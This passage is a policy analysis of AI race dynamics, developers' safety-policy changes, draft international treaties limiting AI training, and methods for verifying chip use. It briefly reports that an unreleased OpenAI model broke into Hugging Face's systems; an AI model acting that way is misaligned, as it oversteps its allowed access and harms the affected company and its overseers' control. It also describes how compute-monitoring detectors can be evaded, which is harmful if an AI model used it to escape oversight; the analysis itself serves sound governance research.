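In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams that know no one's capability, including their own, never run a greater risk than teams that know more. But in the bottom row of the table, teams that know only their own capability run a greater risk than teams that know everyone's. Which of these two conditions is more dangerous depends on enmity and on how much skill matters. The paper's summary, that danger increases the more teams know about capabilities, is therefore a little too strong. Adding competitors can also make the race safer when teams know only their own capability and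 skill matters a lot, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues could reasonably say that AI researchers were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Developers now release models that competitors can test the same day. They know less about one another's unreleased systems, but the situation is much closer to the right-hand column than it was in 2013.

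The table covers only knowledge of capability, c, so it doesn't imply that inspecting developers for compliance with a safety rule would be dangerous. Those inspections produce information about s, which has quite different effects.

If all teams agree to keep s = 1 and do so, the most capable team wins and there is no disaster. But a runner-up that trails by Δ could secretly lower its s to just under 1 − Δ and win, for an expected payoff of about 1 − Δ instead of the 1 − e it would get by keeping the agreement and losing. It therefore has a reason to cheat whenever the gap Δ is smaller than its enmity e. This is essentially always the case at enmity 1, and it is the case in three-quarters of two-team races at enmity 0.5. A leader who suspects this has a reason to cheat first. If each team can see the other's precautions and has time to respond, much of the temptation goes away. Cheating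 would gain a team no lead, because its rival would notice and match it, and an honest team would no longer have to cut corners out of fear.

In practice the two kinds of knowledge are hard to separate, because anyone who examines a laboratory's safety work closely will probably also learn how far along the laboratory is. But secrecy, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, makes it harder for teams to build the trust they need to reach an agreement. An ideal check would show whether a laboratory is complying and reveal very little else.

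### Putting people in a race

Unlike the teams in the model, real people don't calculate perfectly. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online and paired them as rival technology companies. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player one step forward, while Unsafe moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and a tie split the prize. Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out all of that player's earnings from the race. Its probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%,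 60% or 90% depending on the group.

The researchers registered two predictions before collecting data. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they played. The data supported neither prediction. After the first round, Unsafe play averaged 55.8% at the 60% maximum and 56.4% at the 90% maximum. In a third group, added later with a maximum of 10%, it averaged 64.0%, a modest but statistically significant difference.

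The payoffs may explain some of this. If two players both play Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 units on average. If both play Unsafe throughout, each expects about 61 units when the maximum risk of a setback is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. But against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in nine rounds is enough to win the whole prize, and even in the riskiest group it carries only a 10% chance of a setback. Once the opponent has played Unsafe too, a player has to keep doing so to stay level.

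The opponent's previous move did predict Unsafe play. In the simpler statistical models, the odds of a player choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. Fernández Domingos and Han also emphasize falling behind, including in their title, but the evidence for it is weaker. The effect applies when both players chose Safe in the previous round. It is barely statistically significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). In the simpler models, the estimate is weakly in the opposite direction.

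These patterns also come from exploratory analysis done after the researchers' predictions had failed, so another experiment would have to confirm them. Each move depends on the whole history of the game, so the figures are associations and don't isolate the effect of a single move.

More importantly, every participant had a rival. Without a group that developed the technology alone, the experiment can't show whether competition makes people take more risk, which is the main question. The setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model hurts everyone. Online volunteers playing for a few pounds have no board, regulator or reputation to worry about. The experiment does make it plausible that unsafe conduct spreads from one competitor to another, and that raising the penalty for an accident may deter risk-taking less than one would hope.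 Both effects would favour rules that let competitors see each other behaving safely.

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same game with language models as the players. Over the first five rounds, average Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Instructions that described a company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. The researchers closely tested the comprehension of only one model, a small one. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The results are therefore weak evidence about races and mainly a warning against using language models as stand-ins for people in this kind of research.

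### What developers have done since 2025

AI developers write down what they will do if their models become dangerous, and two of the leading developers have since made parts of those commitments depend on what their rivals do.

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model it rated above "medium" risk. Under the revised framework, OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself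 decides whether it has met them, and it would make that decision just after a competitor's release.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and removed what Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe as a commitment to pause. Under earlier versions, the company would stop training more capable models if it couldn't make them acceptably safe, regardless of what anyone else did. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME it made no sense to make such commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead".

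Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, those developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separates the measures it plans to take regardless from a more demanding list that it recommends for the whole industry but won't promise to follow alone.

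An appendix to the policy describes two situations in which Anthropic does commit to delay a highly capable model (roughly, one that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress). If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all of its closest competitors can make that argument for their own models, it will match or exceed their safety.

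In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader at equilibrium is only as careful as its lead allows, and Anthropic has written down a version of that rule. Anthropic's other condition depends on knowing that rivals are complying, which is the kind of information that makes a race safer. The appendix doesn't cover a close race against a competitor whose safety is poor or unknown, which is the most dangerous case in the model. However, Anthropic adds that it would strongly consider pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

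It is harder to tell how much of this change was due to competition. Anthropic (2026) also gave other reasons for the rewrite: its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly, and some of the security measures it would eventually need are ones no company can achieve alone. A developer without rivals would still have had at least the testing and security problems. Blaming competitors is also convenient for any company that wants fewer restrictions. And Anthropic says the situation it fears, in which it pauses and careless rivals overtake it, hasn't yet arisen, so it loosened the commitment in anticipation.

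The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any laboratory's safety promises worthless. That is harsher than the evidence requires, because a company can drop a pledge and still be careful. But a pledge is most useful when it is hard to keep, and Anthropic made its commitment conditional in those situations.

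### Slowing down, and racing to the top

Some evidence points the other way. In the summer of 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI also found early signs that Astra, a model it was about to release, might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI paused two weeks of training meant to prepare models for release, kept its largest planned training run of that type on hold, and stopped a significant number of research projects until they met a tougher security standard. It also began to rewrite the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the break-in and the findings about Astra made it more urgent to strengthen safeguards at every stage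 of training.

So a developer in the middle of a race can slow down. The model leaves no room for this, because its only accident is the final one. Real developers get smaller accidents first, and these can hurt the company responsible before they hurt anyone else. How far that helps depends on whether the really dangerous failures give any warning, and two weeks is a modest price. (The same episode might also be an example of racing developers taking too little care in the first place, though nobody has shown that competition was the reason.)

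Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes the more general counter-argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company that adopts responsible practices puts pressure on the others to match them, because talented people prefer to work there and customers and journalists sometimes respond as well. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. Competitors can also copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes.

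There is some evidence that one developer's safety measures can spread to others. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies. Some companies have also built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests, and California, New York and the EU now require leading developers to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic credits its policy with encouraging its competitors and helping to inform the laws. The timing is consistent with that claim, but a company is a poor judge of its own influence, and Anthropic's rivals were under the same public pressure.

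In the model's terms, Amodei is disputing the score, c − s. If precautions attract better researchers, they add to capability as well as slowing the team, so a team can be safer without falling behind. That is probably true of some precautions, especially those that outsiders can see and that barely slow development, such as a published policy or a filter on a finished product. It is much less plausible for a six-month delay that lets a rival release first.

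Amodei concedes much of this. In the essay, he calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and admits that a company influences the others most when it leads, although leading also speeds up the whole field. He now wants laws that would impose speed limits on AI development, which would be unnecessary if setting an example were enough. Earlier in the year, according to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. OpenAI's pause that summer suggests that one can, at least for a short time.

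Anthropic's policy also says that if a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it. Anthropic will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

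## What would a binding global agreement contain?

In international law, "binding" mostly means that a state that has joined a treaty can't lawfully change the terms by itself, whereas a company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It doesn't mean that anybody can force the state to comply. There is no world police force, and the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute only if the states involved have accepted its jurisdiction.

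### From signature to law

A treaty binds only the states that consent to it, and consent usually takes two steps. A government first signs the treaty to show that it intends to join, and later ratifies it to commit itself. Between signing and ratifying, it must not act to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it doesn't yet have to meet all the treaty's obligations. A US president can ratify a treaty only after two-thirds of the senators voting have approved it. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify.

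Treaties place duties on states, but companies train most AI, so each government would also need domestic laws that companies must obey. The U.S. Congress, for example, passed a law in 1998 to apply the Chemical Weapons Convention to American firms, and it amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

States can also leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies the general rules, which come from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969. A state may withdraw in the way the treaty allows, or at any time if all the other parties agree. If the treaty has no withdrawal clause, a state has no right to leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. (The United States signed the Vienna Convention but never ratified it, though it accepts much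 of it as customary law.)

A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a state from a treaty, but only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were essential to their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke thinks the most likely case is a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance to build more advanced AI than the members. But people who draft AI treaties discuss that danger constantly, so a state would struggle to argue that nobody had foreseen it.

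Finke assumes, pessimistically, that the great powers would keep an AI agreement mainly because breaking it would damage their reputations. If so, a binding agreement is stronger than a pledge because its terms are clearer and breaking them would hurt a government more politically, but it still depends on governments wanting to keep it.

### An agreement run by two countries

The most detailed draft so far is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles with commentary. Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would have to revise.

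Under the draft, each state promises not to build superintelligence, to stop anyone in its territory from building it, and to avoid activities that materially advance towards it. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody can safely test for that ability, which is also a weakness of Alex Sobel's British bill. To get round this, the parties presume that anyone who develops AI without authorisation and breaks the training limits was aiming for superintelligence, so in practice the limits matter more than the definition.

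An Executive Council sets policy and the budget. Its first members are the United States and China, each with a veto, and they can admit others. The council appoints the head of a technical body, which tracks chips, reviews training runs and proposes changes to the limits. In an emergency the head can change a limit immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

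Scher and colleagues give the two countries this role because most frontier AI development happens there, and because a small council can act quickly. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. So a lasting halt would need both the two countries' agreement and enforcement in the rest of the world.

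The terms are hard on states without a council seat. By default, a treaty amendment binds only the states that accept it, but under this draft amendments bind all parties as soon as the council agrees on them. France or India would therefore consent in advance to whatever amendments the United States and China later agreed on, though they could make recommendations and attend a review conference every three years. Scher and colleagues want other powerful states to be able to negotiate for council seats, and it is hard to imagine many of them joining without one.

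The veto would also let either of the two leading countries block a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its own territory, because the council must approve such visits unanimously. Each country could still fall back on its own intelligence services.

Taiwan raises another problem of consent, because it makes most of the world's AI chips but many governments don't recognise it as a state. The draft's commentary suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement for the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Taiwan isn't a party to the treaty, but it has declared itself bound by the treaty's principles and lets international inspectors in.

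The draft has no article on signature or ratification, and no rule on how many states must join before it takes effect. Negotiators could add these later, but the threshold matters a great deal. A low one, such as two states, would leave the first members holding back while others were still free to catch up, and a high one, such as fifty, might keep the agreement from ever taking effect.

### Limits on training and chips

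A developer could train a model freely with up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site and could use only techniques on an approved list. Above 10²⁴ FLOP, states would ban training, apart from specific exemptions. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10²³ FLOP. People could keep using those models, many of which are free to download and impossible to recall.

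Developers have already passed these limits. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the proposed maximum. OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B took about 5×10²⁴. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and Aguirre estimates that the leading models of early 2025 used 10 to 100 times that much.

Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because a limit that is too high could be disastrous. They also expect the same amount of compute to buy more capability over time. Historically, better algorithms have cut the compute needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, the time until a developer could match DeepSeek-R1 without going over 10²⁴ FLOP would be

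ln 4 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 1.3 years,

which was up by about the spring of 2026. A model that took 10²⁶ FLOP in early 2025 would come within the limit after about 4.2 years, in 2029. A cap on compute alone would therefore delay developers by a few years and then stop working.

The chip rule is meant to make secret training impractical. Nobody could keep a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. An H100 is a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and an H100-equivalent is the same computing capacity on any hardware. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

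The number 16 follows from the training limits. Running at half its top speed with 8-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and sixteen of them perform about 1.6×10¹⁶. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take

10²² ÷ (1.6×10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, while reaching 10²⁴ FLOP would take two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could do it in less than three hours, so a monthly visit from an inspector would be of little use there.

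Many owners would have to move smaller clusters into larger, monitored buildings, but they could keep their chips and use them remotely. The draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the limit, while its appendix allows two years to find those with 16 to 100 chips. The longer period looks more realistic, since small clusters are the hardest to find.

Factories could also keep making AI chips as long as inspectors tracked each one, and the council could cap annual production. This keeps existing AI services running, but it shortens breakout time, which is how long a state that abandoned the agreement would need to build what the agreement forbids. If states destroyed all AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues think rebuilding might take a decade or more. They instead propose keeping the chips and relying on monitoring, which is cheaper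 but leaves everyone less time to react.

The draft focuses on training because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by being run. That assumption is much weaker now that the best models can find proofs of famous conjectures. Scher and colleagues themselves warn that once AI can do much of AI research, an agreement must control how people run models as well as how they train them. An agreement signed today would probably need such controls, which the draft hardly develops.

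### Research limits and exemptions

Since better algorithms would gradually make the compute cap ineffective, the draft also restricts research. The restrictions cover new methods that make general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would classify each restricted topic as controlled, meaning states supervise the work, or prohibited. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research.

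Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea but argue that it is necessary here. They worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Another jump like that could make the limits obsolete before anyone had time to lower them.

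Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities. The head of the technical body could also exempt activities such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing. Exempt projects could train models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP under supervision. These exemptions would preserve much of what people want from AI, but they would also give developers a strong reason to describe general research as medical research. In addition, a technique that makes a drug-discovery model cheaper to train may work just as well on a chatbot.

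### How the halt would end

Scher and colleagues intend the halt to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest several possible conditions for lifting it. Alignment researchers would need a record of solving problems over many years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. The world would also need strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to build superintelligence. Governments could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

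None of these conditions appears in the fifteen articles. The agreement has unlimited duration, and its limits change when the council agrees to change them. Legally, it is closer to a ban that the United States and China can lift together than to a halt with a built-in test. Finke examined major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and likewise found none that specified when its purpose would be complete.

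Finke recommends a fixed period, during which a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing the limits. This postpones the hardest question until people know more, and a government may find a fixed term easier to accept than an open-ended one. But developers who expected the limits to expire could spend the period preparing to race, and they would know when to lobby. If a council of experts made the decision instead, governments might ignore it, because the experts might be more cautious than the governments they advise or weigh unemployment against extinction differently.

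The two proposals differ even more on withdrawal. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build, and members would need to be able to respond if an outsider started building one. The MIRI draft requires twelve months. During that time, the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, the others may still act against it if it tries to build superintelligence.

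A government that joined the agreement could leave only by giving up its data centres. This requirement makes sense if one superintelligence anywhere endangers everyone. But it also makes joining a much bigger decision, and a state that had decided to race would have no reason to hand over its chips before leaving.

### Other designs

Proposals that sound similar can differ enormously in what they would stop.

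| Design | What it limits | Who decides | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, unmonitored chip clusters, and some research | The United States and China, each with a veto | When both agree |
| 2023 compute-cap treaty | AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and all AGI and superintelligence | Member states, then an agency they have yet to create | When the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely |
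| Aguirre's caps | More than 10²⁷ FLOP in total, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | National governments, backed by an international agreement | After much better science and a global discussion |
| Multi-sovereign design | Advanced AI work outside a few shared sites | A joint organisation, which a minority of members can stop | Members gradually regain control of compute |

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) sets the same ceiling as MIRI, with safety regulation from 10²¹ FLOP upwards. But it bans possessing and using systems above the ceiling as well as developing them, so anyone with a copy of DeepSeek-R1 would have to delete it. The treaty also bans AGI, which it defines as systems that perform at human level on a wide variety of intellectual tasks. The best current models arguably already meet that definition. The treaty would have caused much less disruption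 in 2023 than it would now.

Miotti's treaty includes the usual provisions for state consent that MIRI's draft lacks. It is open to every state, requires ratification, and gives the United States and China no special role. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. They would also negotiate the creation of an international agency, which would study how to control powerful AI and could lift the ceiling once it was confident that such AI could be built safely. This sets out more clearly than MIRI's draft how the restrictions would end, but the agency judging whether powerful AI can be built safely might also be the one building it.

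Aguirre would set the cap at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times higher than MIRI's. No developer had used that much when the essay appeared in March 2025, so the cap would not have required anyone to stop then. If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, the gap between the two caps equals a little over six years of algorithmic progress. Aguirre means the cap only as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing to deter companies from building AGI. Aguirre's limit on speed, roughly equivalent to 100,000 H100s, would restrict how fast a finished model can run, which MIRI's training limits don't address.

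Under a multi-sovereign design, states would move most frontier compute into a few sites under a joint organisation, and developers could do advanced AI research only there. Development would continue, but the organisation and all member states could monitor it. A minority of members, perhaps 30%, could switch the chips off even if the organisation wanted to continue. The design is modelled on the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed the coal and steel industries of six countries, including France and West Germany, under a common authority after the Second World War. As trust grew, members would regain control over more of the compute, in shares that reflected population and need.

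This design gives smaller countries far more influence than MIRI's does. A low threshold for stopping work makes it hard for a few strong members to protect a dangerous project, but it also lets a bloc delay everyone else's work to extract concessions. The United States would have the most to hand over because it has the most compute.

### Waiting for a warning sign

Governments that doubt the danger might prefer an agreement that restricts little until something goes wrong. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes something close to this, a "conditional" treaty. It would take effect immediately and require developers above a compute threshold to undergo audits of their models, security and management. An international network of government AI safety institutes could halt development, but only if it judged the risks unacceptable.

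This would be much less burdensome at the start, and parts of it resemble existing law. The EU's AI Act already places extra duties on models that take more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The weak point is the judgement that triggers the pause. As Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge, tests of AI models are immature, and the UK's AI Security Institute has said such tests can't certify a system as safe. An alarming result doesn't prove danger either, since a model that answers questions about biology may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon.

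Scher and colleagues reject waiting because nobody knows how to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who might run it. A treaty that stayed entirely dormant until an agreed warning sign appeared would make this problem worse. States would have to choose the sign in advance and then agree that it had appeared, when the model's owner would have a strong incentive to dispute it.

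### The price, and where to begin

Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Verification could leak sensitive information. Industry and financial markets would lose money. Some of the powers involved could also help an authoritarian government, although they think the present course carries a greater risk of that. They don't quantify these drawbacks. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify accepting them, so someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could agree with every other step of the argument and still reject the agreement.

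They also say that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. By their account, neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough about superintelligence in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

They therefore sketch a gradual route, as an illustration and not a recommendation. The two governments would begin with a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. Next they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other before very large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. The full agreement would begin only after that, followed by work on the problems that stand in the way of safe superintelligence. If that work succeeded, superintelligence would eventually be built.

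Arms control has often grown in this way, but with AI, delay makes the final agreement harder. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks at the same rate. A limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would be too many. Scher and colleagues already expect clusters of fewer than 100 chips to be quite difficult to find.

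## Could inspectors tell how AI chips are being used?

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone can copy data and algorithms in minutes, but compute comes from physical chips that somebody has to buy, power and cool. The chips are expensive, frontier development takes thousands of them, and very few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need.

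Inspectors would therefore do better to monitor chips than ideas. They would have to find existing chips, track new ones, and check how all of them are used.

### How far sixteen chips could get

MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites and would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training. Real training runs don't reach that speed, so suppose they average 40% of it. In a year, or about 3.15×10⁷ seconds, sixteen chips perform

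16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 3.15×10⁷ ≈ 2×10²³ FLOP,

so reaching 10²⁴ takes about five years. (With 8-bit numbers at half of top speed it takes only two, and a cheat would presumably try that.) Put another way, 10²⁴ FLOP is about 80 chip-years, which means 80 H100s for a year or 1,000 for a month.

### Finding the chips that already exist

The search would start with sales records, company documents and building permits. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has matched only 15% to specific buildings, but it looked only for large sites. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the remaining chips to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of small companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving about a million unaccounted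 for. That number is a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster and isn't evidence that one exists. A million H100s would need around a gigawatt of power, so they would be very hard to hide in one place.

Records can show who bought a chip but may not show where it is, so inspectors would also look for the buildings that house the chips. AI chips turn almost all their electricity into heat, so data centres need cooling equipment, which is mainly what distinguishes them from warehouses in satellite images. The descriptions in this table follow Koopmanschap and Barten, and the times assume 40% use.

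| H100s | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 800 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 1 month | 80 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant on an oddly small building | 3 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 100 to 150 MW | The same on a far larger scale | 7 hours | 10 months |

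Joshua Clymer's automated classifier for satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think satellites can reliably find sites down to about 10,000 H100s. They admit this figure comes from a single analysis and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

Electricity records have the same problem. Unlike most businesses, a data centre draws nearly constant power day and night. One estimate puts the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which is probably an undercount but still few enough for inspectors to visit every site. At 0.1 MW there are 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity. Satellites can also operate without anyone's permission, but a government hiding a data centre is unlikely to hand over its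 power company's records.

All this assumes that nobody is trying to hide AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten couldn't rule out a state hiding a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think a site at the upper end would be hard to conceal.

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether AI chips could be hidden from inspectors under the sea. The water would cool the chips well, existing types of cable could supply the power, and the waste heat would rarely show at the surface. But repairs would be difficult. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours, and common faults require somebody to unplug or clean a part. Construction would also be conspicuous, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay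 the power cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site, or one disguised as ordinary industry, more likely.

How much a hidden site matters depends on the limit it evades. Breaking Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would take one of the largest and most visible data centres ten months, whereas a container in a car park would be enough to break MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. A stricter limit is therefore harder to check from the air, but it also leaves a wider margin for error. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP is well behind the frontier today, so missing one wouldn't be a disaster until better algorithms made such models dangerous.

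A secret data centre also needs engineers, electricians and managers, any of whom might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three of them rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and spying. Governments could start on these with little preparation. It is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened those people are.

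### Following new chips from the factory

Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the production line and follow it through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Governments would normally refuse to let chips or chip-making machines go anywhere else, and would halt production at any factory that inspectors couldn't monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough today, since a secret factory for frontier chips isn't feasible. Inspectors would also need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins, because no new chips would reach the hidden sites afterwards.

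AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a cruder version that needs even less. The leading chip producers would have to hand over their production and sales records, and inspectors would compare these with the chips that developers declare. Chipmakers would lose some commercial privacy, but the records contain nothing about anyone's models.

Someone then has to make sure the chips stay where they are. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways of doing this. In the simpler one, inspectors visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras. They could begin immediately, but the host country would have to let them in.

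The other way is to have each chip prove its own location. Servers at known places send the chip a message, and it replies using a secret key stored inside it. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. By delaying the reply, the owner can make the chip seem further away, but not closer. This reveals only a rough location, and inspectors don't have to visit. However, someone who extracted the key could put it in another device at the declared site and take the chip elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart think chips would probably need better protection against tampering before this could work.

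They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, the basic method is to account for the hours the chips ran. The operator declares what the chips did, and inspectors check the declarations and work out whether the unexplained hours would be enough for a forbidden training run.

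Inspectors might need to notice when an operator hides even a small share of a data centre's work. A data centre with 10,000 H100s supplies 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 of them. If runs of that size were forbidden, an operator who hid a tenth of the work could finish one every month. With 100,000 chips, hiding 1% would be enough. Under a 10²⁷ FLOP cap, the operator of the larger data centre would have to hide all of its work for about ten months to finish a forbidden run.

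**Power.** Training and inference (running a finished model) draw electricity differently. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded 23.4 hours of current. Kimpson fitted a detector only to permitted work (inference and idling), so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with inference, it detected all 188 training episodes, typically within three seconds. It gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

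These results are excellent, but they come from a tiny model on a single chip. At the same false-alarm rate, 100,000 chips would set off more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine the signals. That rate is also uncertain, because it was estimated from a single alarm. More worryingly, the detector needs an honest recording of permitted work to start from. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold, detection of one kind of hidden training fell to zero, and the verifier had no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would need to be sure what the chip was doing during the recording, which is a smaller version of the problem they are trying to solve.

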